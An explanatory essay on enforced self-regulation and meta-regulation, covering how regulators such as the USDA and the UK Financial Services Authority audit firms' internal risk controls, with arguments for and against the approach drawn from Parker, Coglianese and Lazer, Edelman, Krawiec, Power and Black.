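# Enforced self-regulation and meta-regulation: regulators that audit a firm's own risk controls

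## What an internal risk function is and how regulators deal with it

Under enforced self-regulation and meta-regulation, the state makes a firm run its own controls on the harm it may cause, audits those controls, and punishes the firm when they fail. At a meat plant, for example, a government inspector checks whether the plant's own testers would have caught a bad batch, instead of testing the meat directly. Governments have used versions of this design for food, mines, railways, chemical plants, pollution and retail finance. The main question is whether an outside check strengthens a firm's own risk staff or replaces them.

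American meat inspection shows the difference between inspecting a product and auditing a firm's own controls. Coglianese and Lazer (2003), in *Management-Based Regulation*, describe the older routine, known as "poke and sniff", in which inspectors from the US Department of Agriculture (USDA) look at carcasses and smell them, working in meat plants continuously as the law requires. But inspectors can seldom see or smell microbes, and a plant may have to ship fresh meat before laboratory results come back. So in 1996 the USDA issued rules based on a system called Hazard Analysis and Critical Control Points (HACCP). Each plant draws a flow chart of its process and lists what could go wrong at every stage. It picks the points where staff can remove or reduce a hazard, sets a limit for each point, and decides how often to check it. It also writes down what staff will do when the process breaches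 a limit, and keeps records of all this for inspectors to read.

Under these rules an inspector can fail a plant whose meat is clean if the plant would not have noticed contamination. Judging a plant's controls takes different skills from inspecting carcasses. The General Accounting Office, which audited federal agencies for Congress, reported in 2002 that USDA staff in the plants could judge whether workers followed a plan but not whether the plan was any good. Officials in the two largest inspection offices thought they might need up to five more years to review every plan in their areas.

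### The people inside the firm

An internal risk function is the people and procedures inside a firm that find, assess and limit the harm the firm may cause. In a bank it includes compliance officers, who check the business against the law, and internal auditors, who check whether everyone else's controls work. In a small meat plant it may be two people with thermometers and a logbook. *Reframing Compliance* (Baer, 2025) describes the commonly accepted purpose of corporate compliance as helping society enforce the law. On this view, the company's internal monitoring adds to the government's power to detect and punish misconduct, and the higher risk of punishment deters it.

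Firms have their own reasons to employ people to manage risk. A food company known for making its customers ill will lose business. But, as Coglianese and Lazer point out, contaminated food is hard to trace to a particular plant, so each plant bears only part of the cost of its own carelessness.

That gap is why managers overrule risk staff. A tester who holds back a shipment costs the plant a sale today, but the illness she prevents doesn't appear in any accounts. She also works for the managers who have to make the delivery date. Gilad (2010), in *Enlisting Commitment to Internal Compliance via Reframing and Delegation*, draws on earlier research to attribute compliance staff's influence in such disputes to professional autonomy, executive backing, and the regulator's support. Lower down the firm, employees who distrust their managers doubt that anyone will reward them for following the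 rules if they miss a production target. Some firms don't need to overrule their testers. The review essay *All Cretans Are Liars*, on a book about the drug industry by the criminologist John Braithwaite, describes companies that hide faults from government inspectors by using scientists they can trust not to submit unfavorable results.

Gilad's own case is British retail finance, where repeated scandals over the "mis-selling" of pensions and other products had embarrassed the industry. In July 2004 the Financial Services Authority (FSA), then the country's financial regulator, relaunched its Treating Customers Fairly initiative. The FSA told firms to examine every part of their business for risks to fair treatment and to fix what they found. For about three years little happened. Compliance departments compared their firm's practice with the regulator's expectations and mostly reported no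 gaps worth fixing, since executives were sure that they already treated customers fairly. At one bank the compliance department commissioned outside consultants, whose unflattering reports "frightened people a little bit", as the project's director put it, but the work still did not get the sponsorship it needed.

That changed under pressure from the FSA, which wrote to individual chief executives, set deadlines, and cited the duty of fair treatment in 67% of its notices fining firms in 2007, up from none in 2002. When it reviewed the industry in March 2008, 87% of large and medium-sized firms failed, and senior managers finally put money and people into the work. Gilad's evidence comes from interviews with 55 people, many of whom ran these programmes and may have thought well of them for that reason. Still, their accounts agree that most firms changed little until the regulator escalated,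 and that its deadlines and failed reviews moved senior managers more than anything their compliance staff had told them. Many firms then moved the programme from the compliance department to marketing, operations or customer service. Gilad thinks this won over managers who resented regulation, but risked replacing the regulator's goals with the firm's.

### From prescribing the method to leaving it to the firm

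*Meta-Regulation and Self-Regulation* (Coglianese and Mendelson, 2010) describes the conventional view of regulation as a choice between leaving businesses to act as they like and taking away their discretion with rules and sanctions. Governments also have many options between these two. Coglianese and Lazer sort the options by when the regulator steps in. They divide a firm's work into a planning stage, in which it decides how to operate, an acting stage, in which it operates, and an output stage, which covers its products and side effects such as pollution and injuries. The table adds two options beyond their three basic types and shows what each option leaves to the firm's own risk staff.

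| What the regulator does | Stage | Example | Work left to the firm's risk staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prescribes the method (technology-based regulation) | Acting | A rule that names the pollution control equipment a factory must install | Run and maintain the equipment |
| Prescribes the result (performance-based regulation) | Output | A limit on workers' exposure to a chemical | Find any way of staying under the limit |
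| Requires management of the risk (management-based regulation) | Planning, and often acting | HACCP in US meat plants | Find the hazards, choose the controls, check them, keep records |
| Approves and enforces the firm's own rules (enforced self-regulation) | Planning and acting | Canadian fish processing comes near it: the regulator approves each safety plan in advance | Write the rules, police them, report breaches |
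| Leaves it to the firm (self-regulation) | None | ISO 14001, a voluntary standard for environmental management | Whatever managers choose to support |

A rule that prescribes a method gives risk staff the least to do, and the firm may stop thinking for itself about how to reduce risk. Coglianese and Lazer note that a factory required to buy a particular control device may come to rely on it and overlook process changes that would have reduced its use of the chemical. A rule that prescribes a result lets the firm decide how to achieve it, but the regulator has to be able to measure the result. This works for chimney smoke but works badly for an explosion that may happen once in thirty years. The theory of management-based regulation addresses which conditions favour each type of rule.

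Rules that require firms to manage their own risks vary a lot in how much they demand. A Massachusetts law makes heavy users of toxic chemicals study and plan how to use less, but doesn't require them to carry out the plan. HACCP does require a plant to carry out its plan. The US Environmental Protection Agency's rule on chemical accidents is much more detailed than either, listing the situations for which a plant must have written instructions, including start-up after an emergency shutdown. A rule that only requires "appropriate" procedures gives an inspector little to enforce and lets a friendly inspector interpret it generously, but if the rule spells everything out, the regulator is back to prescribing the method. In practice regulators mix the options. The USDA set limits for Salmonella and E. coli alongside HACCP, and the FSA added its fairness initiative to a thick rulebook that it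 mostly kept.

Approval in advance is expensive, which may be why it is less common. Canada approves fish processors' plans before they take effect. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had too few staff to do this, so its inspectors looked at plans when they visited, about once a year. On roughly half of those visits, the product line the inspector had chosen was not running, so the inspector read paperwork. Braithwaite (1982), in *Enforced Self-Regulation*, proposed going much further than approval by making it an offence for a company to break the rules it had written.

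A regulator that leaves risk management to firms may still publish guidance. The European Commission's Eco-Management and Audit Scheme described good environmental management and let firms decide whether to follow it, and many did. Coglianese and Lazer warn that a firm may adopt such voluntary guidelines purely for publicity, and that some firms will be tempted to keep polluting if no regulator enforces their plans.

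### One family, many names

The literature is hard to read because scholars give one design several names and also use the same name for different designs. Coglianese (2020), in *Regulatory Abdication in Practice*, defines meta-regulation as any deliberate effort to get private firms to create their own internal regulations, and treats "management-based regulation" as another name for it. The website *What is meta-regulation?*, which accompanies a book, gives the term's best-known meaning as an arrangement in which a business writes its own rules and submits them to the regulator for approval. This arrangement is most of what Braithwaite called enforced self-regulation.

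Gilad calls a regime "process-oriented" if it mandates and monitors a firm's evaluation, design and management of its own operations and controls. The term covers enforced self-regulation, management-based regulation, systems-based regulation, meta-regulation and the newer kind of principles-based regulation, such as the FSA's initiative. These regimes differ in how closely the regulator prescribes the self-evaluation and its goals, and in how many specific rules underlie it. She preferred a new term because "management-based regulation" describes one pure type, while "meta-regulation", as the legal scholar Christine Parker uses it, covers every kind of regulation of self-regulation. Her fuller treatment, *It runs in the family* (2010), reviews the research on these regimes and finds that they tend to improve organisations' performance, though unevenly.

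The narrower terms are still useful for telling the designs apart. Enforced self-regulation means that each firm writes its own rules, the state approves them, an internal unit polices them, and breaking them is an offence. Management-based regulation means that a firm must plan for a risk and manage it, but the rule leaves the method and the result open. In meta-regulation, the state requires firms to evaluate their own controls and then judges the evaluations. All three designs transfer work from the state to the firm. *Accountability infrastructures* (Huising and Silbey, 2021) traces a series of new regulatory models since the 1980s that hand standard setting, programme design and enforcement to the regulated organisation. The internal risk function takes on work that inspectors once did, so regulation depends heavily on how the arrangement affects that function.

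### Crowding in and crowding out

An outside check can strengthen or weaken a firm's internal risk function. Crowding in means that the check leads the firm to build more or better risk control of its own. Crowding out means that the firm does less of its own because it relies on the checker or loses its own motive for the work.

Coglianese and Lazer give an example of how enforcing plans can remove a firm's motive to plan. Suppose a planning exercise has a 10% chance of finding a process that saves the firm $1 million. The expected gain is $100,000, so a firm that can plan for less than that will do so voluntarily. Now suppose the regulator forces firms to carry out whatever their planning reveals, and the exercise also has a 10% chance of finding a measure that helps only the public and costs the firm $2 million. The expected value is now $100,000 minus $200,000, a loss of $100,000 before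 planning costs, so the firm stops planning. If it has already planned, it has a reason to hide what it found. A regulator that enforces plans therefore has to require the planning too, or at least be able to see how firms do it.

With other numbers, the same reasoning gives crowding in. If planning costs $150,000 and there is no $2 million risk, no firm will plan voluntarily, because the expected gain is only $100,000. If the law requires every firm to plan, about one in ten will find the $1 million saving and adopt it willingly. The theory therefore allows both effects, and which one dominates is an empirical question.

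To test how an outside check affects a firm's own effort, a researcher needs to measure that effort before and after the check begins or tightens, and compare it with the effort of similar firms that the check did not reach. The measure has to capture more than compliance, because a firm that appoints a safety officer only because it is required to may gain nothing if the officer has no power to stop a production line.

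Studies of these regimes can measure harm, legal compliance and capability. Harm, such as illnesses, accidents or tonnes of pollutant, is what the public cares about. Legal compliance is whether the firm meets the rule. Capability is whether the internal risk function would find a serious fault and whether managers would act on it.

American food safety has some data on harm, compliance and capability. The USDA found that Salmonella in meat fell by roughly 10 to 60% after HACCP, depending on the product. Illnesses from seven bacteria that the government tracks fell by 23% between 1996 and 2001. Three years after the FDA's rule for fish processors took effect, most processors still had plans that broke it. The nearest thing to a measure of capability is a set of in-depth USDA reviews of 47 meat and poultry plants in 2000 and 2001. The USDA found significant violations at 44 of them, including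 42 with an incomplete hazard analysis, which means that the plant had not properly worked out what could go wrong. The 47 plants were under 1% of those the USDA inspects, and an incomplete document is only indirect evidence of what staff would catch in practice. Even so, contamination was falling while most of the plants reviewed had a poor grasp of their own hazards.

The fall may be partly due to the Salmonella limits, or to changes unrelated to regulation. Coglianese and Lazer warn that before-and-after figures like these do not control for other causes. Their figure for the chemical industry is an example. Damage claims fell by 40% between 1987 and 1997, but the first of the two federal accident-prevention rules dates from 1992, halfway through that period.

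Signs of compliance can also mislead. After the FSA's 2008 review, members of an industry forum observed that the 87% of firms that failed might have been treating customers fairly but been unable to prove it, and that the 13% that passed had the data to prove their fairness but might still be unfair. A compliance officer told Gilad about walking into a subsidiary, seeing new posters about fair treatment all over the walls, and immediately guessing that the regulator had just visited.

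Most studies measure only harm or compliance, probably because agencies already keep accident counts and violation records. This makes crowding out hard to detect. Imagine a plant that produces 100 bad batches a year, of which its testers catch 60, so 40 reach customers. An inspector then catches half of whatever the testers miss. If the testers work as before, 20 bad batches reach customers. If they relax because someone else is checking, and catch only 40, the inspector receives 60 and 30 reach customers. A study of harm would show an improvement from 40 to 30. If the government later withdraws the inspector and the testers still catch only 40, 60 bad batches reach customers, 50% more than before the inspections began.

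## The case for meta-regulation and management-based rules

A regulator could have noticed the relaxed testers in the last example by making the plant measure and report how many bad batches they caught. *The Open Corporation* (Parker, 2002) builds a theory of meta-regulation around duties like this. It starts from responsive regulation, the theory that a regulator should begin with persuasion and escalate to penalties depending on how the firm behaves. That theory is mostly about what the regulator does. Parker later explained, in *From Responsive Regulation to Ecological Compliance* (2021), that she had studied the firm's side, asking what a large company must be like inside for regulation to make it responsible. From fieldwork and a review of research on compliance, she concluded that the company needs internal compliance systems that the state and the public can influence.

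Under enforced self-regulation, the regulator approves a company's rules before anyone has worked under them and then punishes breaches. A company could obey every approved rule and still injure its workers because the rules were poor. In the chapter *Meta-regulation*, Parker (2002) proposes adding a legal duty for companies to evaluate their own self-regulation and report on it. Regulators can then determine whether a company is achieving the law's aims, such as safe workplaces, equal opportunity or a better natural environment.

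### The triple loop

Parker calls this added duty the "triple loop". In each loop, someone looks at the results of a process and changes the process in response. *Reflexive Governance, Regulation and Meta-Regulation* (Scott 2010) places Parker's three loops in the individual programme, in the company's wider management, and in its reports to regulators and other outsiders. Suppose, for example, that a company runs twenty restaurants and the law requires it to pay staff for every hour they work.

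The first loop is inside the pay programme. The company's payroll officer compares rosters with payslips and finds that three restaurants don't pay waiters for the half hour they spend closing up. She arranges the back pay and adds closing time to the monthly check at all twenty restaurants. Without this loop, the company would not know whether anyone followed its pay policy.

In the second loop, senior executives ask why three restaurants underpaid people, and discover that restaurant managers earn a bonus for keeping labour costs low. The payroll officer could correct payslips for years without solving the problem, because only the executives can change the bonus. Scott relates Parker's idea to "double-loop learning", the organisational theorists Chris Argyris and Donald Schön's term for revising the norms and objectives behind a routine as well as the routine itself.

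The third loop goes outside the company. The chain tells the labour regulator and the staff's union what it checked, what it found and what it changed. The regulator reads similar reports from forty other chains. If most of them found unpaid closing time, the regulator's rules on recording hours are probably unclear, and it rewrites them. If one chain reports no underpayment while its competitors report dozens of cases, an inspector visits that chain first. Scott describes this deeper kind of feedback as less about daily compliance than about whether the whole system of rules works and needs revising. An ordinary inspector who fined the three restaurants would have recovered the wages but would not have learned that the rules were unclear or which chain to visit first.

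John Braithwaite and colleagues defined the loops differently in their work on nursing-home inspection, which Scott summarises. In the first loop, an inspector gives feedback to a home. In the second, the home spreads the improvement to all its wings, or its owner spreads it to the other homes in the chain. In the third, the regulator spreads it to every home in the country. The researchers observed that English inspectors, who were self-taught and worked individually, learned less than inspectors in Australia and the United States, who exchanged ideas in teams. In this version, the third loop depends on how inspectors work with each other, which a law can't do much to improve by requiring companies to file reports.

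A company won't have these loops working from the start. Parker describes three phases, in which a company commits to regulating its own conduct, acquires specialised skills and knowledge, and then builds the purpose into how it operates. Outside pressure can change the result at each phase, and she thinks the company needs more of it at the next one. British retail finance fits this account, since executives took the fair-treatment initiative seriously only after the regulator escalated. Parker relies on environmental managers, in-house lawyers and compliance professionals to carry outside values into the firm's decisions. Her theory therefore implies crowding in, since pressure from regulators and the public gives these people something to use in arguments with their managers.

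The obvious weakness is that the company writes the report. If the restaurant chain expects honest findings to bring inspectors and bad publicity, it has a reason to check less carefully. Parker's main safeguard is to involve people other than the regulator.

### Parker's revision

Parker also uses the example of a celebrity chef's restaurant chain that underpays its employees. The labour regulator may lack the staff and authority to audit all the books, but employees and unions can report the underpayment and ask banks, investors, journalists and customers to withdraw support until every restaurant has a proper accounting system. She expects this pressure to affect a whole industry more than inspections could.

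By 2021 she thought regulators and scholars had mostly dropped this part of the theory. They had reduced meta-regulation to a relationship between one regulator and one firm, in which the firm submits its plans and the regulator manages its risk management. Her original theory also assumed strong governments, an active civil society, businesses able to behave well, and a regulator that could revoke a company's licence as a last resort. She says these are often lacking in practice.

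A related worry is that law aimed at internal processes lets a business avoid any real conflict between its profits and the public's interests. Parker (2007), in *Meta-regulation*, a chapter on corporate social responsibility, replies that such law doesn't meet her criteria for meta-regulation, which require rights for customers, employees and local communities. This answers the objection by definition and leaves few real cases on which to test the theory, since she finds only partial examples of law that would qualify. Coglianese responds similarly to Fiona Simon's critical study of Australian electricity regulation, arguing that the regulators Simon studied were too passive to count as meta-regulators.

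Parker's larger change in 2021 was to argue for "ecological compliance", meaning that regulation should keep whole markets within social and ecological limits. She worries that studies of one firm's compliance with one rule miss how markets produce and consume too much. On caged hens, for example, she would ask whether a rule on cages exists, and also who governs how the birds live and with what effect. The restaurant chain could pass every pay audit and still buy eggs from suppliers who treat hens badly, and its payroll officer would have no reason to notice.

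This is a fair warning about what an audit of a firm's risk staff misses. But Parker offers no procedure for ecological compliance as definite as the triple loop, and she says scholars and policymakers are only beginning to develop ways to do it. The 2002 version is still more useful to a regulator deciding how to audit a company.

### When management-based rules fit

Coglianese and Lazer arrive at a similar design through economics. They take the public aim as given and look for the type of rule that achieves it at the lowest total cost to government and firms. Researching, writing and enforcing rules costs money, so the choice depends on what is expensive for the regulator to find out. If that work were free, any type of rule would do, because the government could write a detailed technical rule for each plant and update it whenever the technology changed.

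They single out two costs. The first is the cost of measuring the harm, or something that tracks it closely. Measuring can be easier than it sounds. For example, a regulator can calculate a plant's carbon dioxide emissions from its inputs, without putting a detector on the chimney. The second is the cost of finding a method that suits every firm, which is low if firms have similar operations and stable technology, and high if they don't.

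| | Harm is cheap to measure | Harm is expensive to measure |
|---|---|---|
| Firms are alike and technology is stable | The regulator can prescribe a method or a result | The regulator can prescribe a method |
| Firms differ, or technology keeps changing | The regulator can prescribe a result | The regulator can require firms to manage the risk |

Food plants belong in the bottom right cell, where firms differ and results are hard to measure. Contamination varies even within one batch, so a clean sample doesn't prove that the rest is clean. Even in a narrow industry like fruit juice, the FDA said, no two processors use the same source of ingredients or the same technique, or work in identical buildings. Chemical plants belong there too, because accidents are rare and no laboratory test measures safe handling.

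Coglianese and Lazer also treat the number of firms as a sign that they differ, citing the more than 25,000 facilities covered by a federal workplace rule on hazardous chemicals. The variety of these workplaces, which range from drug factories to public wastewater plants, is stronger evidence, since 25,000 identical filling stations could all follow one method.

Management-based rules are worth trying in that cell, but they aren't guaranteed to work. Firms know more than the regulator about their own hazards, and that is the reason to let them choose the controls. But they still need a motive to use that knowledge for the public's benefit.

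### Planning, carrying out the plan, or both

To analyse that motive, Coglianese and Lazer draw a decision tree with two stages. The firm first decides whether to plan, at a known cost. It then sees what the plan involves and decides whether to carry it out. The regulator can attach a penalty to each stage. The firm cares about the expected penalty, which is the fine multiplied by the chance of being caught.

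Suppose a hazard analysis would cost a meat plant $20,000 and show that it needs a new chiller, at a net cost of $50,000. If the fine for ignoring its own plan is $200,000 and inspectors catch one such plant in ten, the expected penalty is $20,000, so the plant keeps the old chiller. If they catch three in ten, the expected penalty is $60,000 and the plant buys the new one. But a manager who foresees this knows that planning will lead to a total cost of $70,000. She'll skip the analysis unless the expected penalty for having no plan is higher than that, even though the analysis costs only $20,000.

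In the tree, a firm either plans or doesn't, but a real plant could also pay $5,000 for a thin analysis that never mentions the chiller. It would avoid both penalties unless an inspector could tell that something was missing. In discussing enforcement, Coglianese and Lazer warn that firms will tend to write plans that minimise their own costs. A larger fine does little good if the inspector can't recognise a thin plan.

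The tree gives four combinations, depending on what a firm would do if nobody made it.

| Would the firm plan? | Would it carry out the plan? | What the regulator should require | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Nothing, though guidelines may help | Voluntary environmental management schemes |
| No | Yes | Planning | Massachusetts law on toxic chemicals |
| Yes | No | Carrying out the plan, and openness about planning | Firms that look for savings and find costly ways to cut pollution |
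| No | No | Planning and carrying out the plan | Food safety |

The Massachusetts law relies on firms choosing to carry out the projects they identify. In one survey, about 80% of facilities reported that they had carried out at least some of the projects in their plans. The answers were self-reported and one small project was enough to count, so the survey supports the idea that firms will act on a plan voluntarily, but it doesn't show that they will do much.

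Coglianese and Lazer think the last combination is probably the most common. It is also the hardest for a regulator, which has to judge both the planning and how firms carry out their plans. Firms will write cheap plans and follow them if the regulator can judge only whether they follow their plans, or write good plans and leave the expensive parts undone if it can judge only the planning.

### Food safety, choice by choice

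The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention estimated that unsafe food caused about 5,000 deaths and 76 million illnesses a year. Plants bear too little of that harm to plan properly or carry out a plan voluntarily, so the HACCP rules require them to do both. When a process breaches one of the plant's limits, staff must find and remove the cause, prevent a repeat, and keep the affected food off the market. The plant must also check whether its plan is working, which resembles the first of Parker's loops.

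Regulators must also decide how much detail to prescribe. Plants choose their own limits and procedures, but the FDA publishes a long guide for fish processors. A processor may depart from the guide if it can show scientifically that its own method is as safe. Coglianese and Lazer note that firms may treat such guides as binding, and a small processor without a laboratory probably will. It then loses the freedom the design was meant to give it, and its staff have less reason to think about their own hazards.

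Regulators can also hold firms to limits on results, such as the USDA's limits on Salmonella. In 2001 a federal appeals court ruled in a case brought by Supreme Beef Processors that the Salmonella standard exceeded the department's legal authority. The standard measured, at least in part, bacteria already on the raw meat when it reached the plant. So even a result that a laboratory can measure may not show how well a plant managed its own risks.

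A regulator also has to decide whether to approve plans in advance. Coglianese and Lazer give three reasons for doing so: the criteria for a good plan may be vague, firms may treat planning as a paper exercise, and the regulator may have expertise to share. All three seem to apply to food. The main argument against advance approval is cost, but reviewing plans later takes staff too. With a backlog like the USDA's, plants either keep outdated plans until the agency can review new ones, or run new plans for years before anyone examines them.

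The regulator also has to choose how often to visit. An occasional visit is enough to confirm that a plant has bought a refrigerator, but inspectors may have to be there almost constantly to check that staff clean the work surfaces, because staff may clean only when watched. FDA inspectors visit fish plants only occasionally, so they rely heavily on the plants' own records.

Those records are a weak point. One critic of HACCP argued that plants have little reason not to falsify them, particularly without legal protection for whistleblowers. Honest plants may also leave out hazards that are expensive to fix and that an inspector would never spot. Coglianese and Lazer point out that these can be the hazards for which the firm's expertise is most valuable. This is the most serious problem for the theory, because the main reason for the design is to use the firm's knowledge, and in these cases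 the regulator cannot obtain it.

The General Accounting Office found that USDA inspectors weren't consistently identifying repeat violations, partly because the department had no uniform criteria for them. Each plant has its own plan, so each violation is specific to that plant and hard to enter in a common database. This is a problem for the third loop, since an agency that can't compare violations across plants will struggle to see which of its own demands are failing.

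Private auditors might help. Massachusetts requires a state-authorised planner to certify each toxics plan, and the EPA has tried private auditors for its chemical accident rule. Auditors can specialise in one type of plant, and if audits are voluntary, a firm's refusal may suggest that it is riskier and worth a visit. But the firm chooses and pays the auditor, so the auditor has a reason to be lenient. The regulator then has to work out both whether the firm broke the rules and whether the auditor should have noticed.

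### What this implies for risk staff and regulators

Under both theories, an outside check should strengthen a firm's internal risk function. In Parker's theory, risk staff gain influence because regulators and the public back their demands. In Coglianese and Lazer's theory, the law makes firms pay for a search they would otherwise have skipped, and some of the measures they find are in their own interest. Managers are also more likely to think a rule is reasonable, and so to follow it, if their own company wrote it. Coglianese and Lazer add in a footnote that regulation might work by drawing managers' attention to problems they had ignored, though they leave this for others to study. Each of these effects would give risk staff more work, and probably more attention when they report a problem.

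The size of the benefit depends on the setting. Coglianese and Mendelson reviewed the social science on meta-regulation and self-regulation, and treat the strengths and weaknesses of both as varying with policy conditions. *Management-Based Strategies for Improving Private-Sector Environmental Performance*, by Coglianese and Nash, reports that such strategies can improve firms' environmental performance but cautions against overstating this. *Flexible Environmental Regulation*, by Bennear and Coglianese, is less favorable to flexible rules in general, and calls the gains marginal and at times only potential. Coglianese co-wrote all three works, so these doubts come from within the school that developed the idea.

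Whether these approaches work depends partly on the regulator's abilities. If firms will gladly carry out a plan once they have one, Coglianese and Lazer think it may be enough to check their effort, for example whether they hired people with the right training and studied the causes of their hazards. An inspector can do this without knowing the plant better than its staff do. If firms would rather not carry out the plan, the regulator needs to see the data behind it, have the technical skill to judge whether the plan follows from the data, and check that the plant does what the plan requires. To trust the data, it may need to punish falsification, protect whistleblowers and take some measurements itself. For the triple loop, the regulator must also be able to compare firms and change its own rules in response.

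Without these abilities, the incentives in the decision tree push firms the other way. The cheapest response is a plan that looks complete, and risk staff end up producing it and keeping its records tidy. They may also learn not to write down what they find, since an inspector could use it against their employer. American environmental agencies have tried to reduce that fear by assuring firms that they generally won't use internal audit documents in enforcement.

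Coglianese and Lazer end with a problem that better staffing may not solve. Governments turn to management-based rules when they can't measure the harm or find a method that suits every firm, and the same lack of knowledge makes it harder for them to recognise good management when they inspect it.

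## The case against relying on firms' own systems

An inspector who can't recognise good management may accept its outward signs. Critics of these regimes therefore expect symbolic compliance, in which a firm has the required policies and offices on paper but doesn't put them into practice. The best-known studies of symbolic compliance concern American employment law, where courts have judged employers' internal systems for decades.

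### Equal-opportunity offices

Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 bans employers from discriminating by race, colour, religion, sex or national origin, but does not specify what they should do internally to comply. The sociologist Lauren Edelman argued in *Legal Ambiguity and Symbolic Structures* (1992) that employers responded with visible measures, such as equal-opportunity offices and written anti-discrimination rules, that signalled respect for the law while leaving managers mostly free to hire and promote as before.

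The staff of the new offices then worked out what the law meant in practice. For *Internal Dispute Resolution*, Edelman, Erlanger and Lande (1993) interviewed people who handled discrimination complaints inside large organisations. These handlers saw the law as a general standard of fairness and tended to turn the complaints into ordinary management problems. Suppose a woman complains that her supervisor gives the best shifts to men. A court would ask whether he did so because of her sex. A complaint handler may instead ask how to restore good relations, and move her to another team. She may be happier there, but nobody has decided whether the supervisor broke the law, and the next woman on his team may get the same bad shifts.

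Edelman also thought that the employers' version of the law came to influence the courts. For *When Organizations Rule* (2011), she and her colleagues coded 1,024 federal discrimination opinions from 1965 to 1999. Over time, judges became more likely to treat the existence of such offices and procedures as evidence that an employer did not discriminate, without asking whether they worked. The study measures how judges reasoned, so it can't show how much discrimination went on at the companies.

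### Programmes that reduce liability

The legal scholar Kimberly Krawiec extends the argument beyond employment in *Cosmetic Compliance and the Failure of Negotiated Governance*. She points out that American environmental, securities, health care and criminal law all reduce a company's liability if it can show it had an "effective" compliance programme. Courts and agencies find effectiveness hard to judge, particularly after something has gone wrong, and a company can easily imitate the signs of an effective programme. A company that profits from breaking the law can therefore buy a programme, keep breaking the law, and pay less when the government catches it.

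The US federal sentencing guidelines for organisations, adopted in 1991, reduce fines for companies with effective compliance programmes. A judge sets a base fine and multiplies it by a figure between 0.05 and 4, depending on how blameworthy the company was. An effective programme takes three points off the company's culpability score, which can cut the fine by up to 60%. On a base fine of $10 million, for example, the minimum could fall from $10 million to $4 million. Early drafts gave no such credit, but business groups lobbied hard for it, and some people in the compliance industry nicknamed the result "The Ethics Consultants Full Employment Act of 1991".

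Judges gave only two organisations credit for their compliance programmes between 1994 and 2001. But the Environmental Protection Agency and the Department of Health and Human Services copied the idea for their own penalties, and the Justice Department also considers compliance programmes. Firms therefore probably get most of the reward before sentencing, in decisions that are harder for outsiders to study.

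Harassment law has the clearest examples of courts accepting a procedure in place of a result. Under two Supreme Court rulings from 1998, an employer can escape liability for some harassment by supervisors if it took reasonable care to prevent and correct it, and the employee unreasonably failed to use its procedures. In 2002 a federal appeals court accepted a written policy, a complaint procedure that the employee had not used, and a two-hour training session. In a case against the supermarket chain Publix, the employee had complained informally to three managers. The court held that the company did not know about the harassment because she had not used the channels named in its policy, so a procedure meant to inform the company of harassment gave it a legal defense when managers had already been told.

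Krawiec expects waste as well as weak deterrence. Honest companies have to buy programmes they don't need, because any large company will eventually have an employee who breaks the law, and a court will then ask what programme it had. One estimate she cites put American companies' spending on diversity training at $200 to $300 million a year, with mixed results. She also expects lawyers, consultants and compliance staff to interpret vague laws in ways that create more work for themselves. Parker's theory of meta-regulation relies on compliance professionals to bring the public's values into the firm, but Krawiec sees them as an interest group that gains from a bigger programme whether or not it works.

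Companies should get some credit for trying to prevent wrongdoing. If a company that tries hard pays the same penalty as one that doesn't, it has less reason to look for wrongdoing that might later incriminate it. The Supreme Court had a similar worry in 1999, when it protected employers who make good-faith efforts to comply from some punitive damages. So the practical question is whether judges and regulators can tell a real effort from a fake one.

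If Edelman and Krawiec are right, firms should add policies, hotlines and training courses when the law begins to reward them, while misconduct stays about the same. The parts of a programme that outsiders can check quickly should also spread faster than the parts that constrain managers, such as a compliance officer's power to stop a deal. The evidence supports some of these predictions. In a 2000 survey of ethics officers, 53% said the sentencing guidelines had a lot of influence on their organisation's commitment to ethics. Krawiec finds no correlation in the research between the programmes the guidelines recommend and lower misconduct. She also cites a study that found top managers' support mattered more than outside pressure, which mostly led to formal changes unconnected to daily work.

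These correlations are weak evidence, because companies with the worst problems may be the most likely to set up programmes. A programme that worked could then look useless compared with companies that never needed one. Krawiec doesn't claim that such programmes are inherently bad, or that all cooperative regulation will fail. Her cases also differ from meta-regulation, because a judge sees a programme after an alleged violation, through the arguments of opposing lawyers, while a regulator can visit when nothing has gone wrong, watch staff at work and return the next year. These visits help only if inspectors can judge a safety plan, which the USDA's often couldn't.

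### Audit as ritual

Frequent visits don't help much if the auditor only reads files. Michael Power, an accounting scholar at the London School of Economics, made this argument in *The Audit Society: Rituals of Verification* (1997). He wrote about Britain, where auditing had spread from company accounts to hospitals, universities and other public services. Auditors could seldom judge the work of these services directly, so they checked the systems meant to control it. Organisations then had to produce something an auditor could check, such as targets, signatures and complete records.

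Power describes two ways an audit can go wrong. An organisation may keep its audit paperwork separate from its real work, which he calls decoupling, or the audit may change the work for the worse, which he calls colonisation. If nurses on a hospital ward must record hourly checks on each patient, decoupling might mean that a nurse fills in the whole column at the end of her shift, and colonisation that she wakes patients at three in the morning so that the form is accurate. An auditor would find complete forms either way, and the public would feel reassured. Power calls audit a ritual because it can reassure the public whatever auditors learn about the work.

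The size of a firm's internal risk function can be a misleading measure of how well it controls risk. A bank might double its risk staff after a regulator begins auditing its controls, and the new people might spend all their time preparing for audits. This would look like crowding in, but the staff would be no more likely to notice a dangerous loan. If the old staff also had to help with the audit files, they would be less likely to notice one than before.

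If Power is right, we should expect organisations that fail badly to have often had good audit reports shortly before, and governments to respond by ordering more auditing, since each failure looks like a gap in the checks. A sceptic could reply that a list of such failures proves little by itself, because the disasters that auditors prevent get no publicity. A better test would be whether organisations with good audit results later had fewer accidents than those with bad results. If accident rates were similar, the audits would be measuring paperwork rather than safety.

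The legal scholar Julia Black found similar problems in financial regulation. *Paradoxes and failures* examines meta-regulation and three other techniques that regulators used before the financial crisis of 2007 and 2008: principles-based regulation, which gives firms broad duties instead of detailed rules; risk-based regulation, which concentrates supervisors' time on the most serious risks; and enrolment, which gets outsiders to do part of the regulator's work. Advocates had promised that these methods would be flexible and give regulators more capacity. Black argues that in the crisis they could turn out to be out of touch or indulgent, and that they focused heavily on auditable systems and processes.

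She also argues that enrolment can make the whole system more vulnerable. For example, if regulators let every bank rely on the same few rating agencies to judge its investments, one agency's mistake will reach all the banks at once. A regulator that inspects each bank separately could approve every bank's process and miss the danger, because the danger comes from the banks all relying on the same agencies. This risk is smaller when regulators inspect meat plants one at a time, since one plant's bad batch doesn't usually contaminate its competitors' meat.

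In September 2007, the Financial Services Authority was escalating its fairness initiative, which was principles-based regulation. That same month, Northern Rock, a mortgage lender it supervised, had to ask the Bank of England for emergency funding. So a regulator can push firms hard on one kind of internal control and overlook another that matters more.

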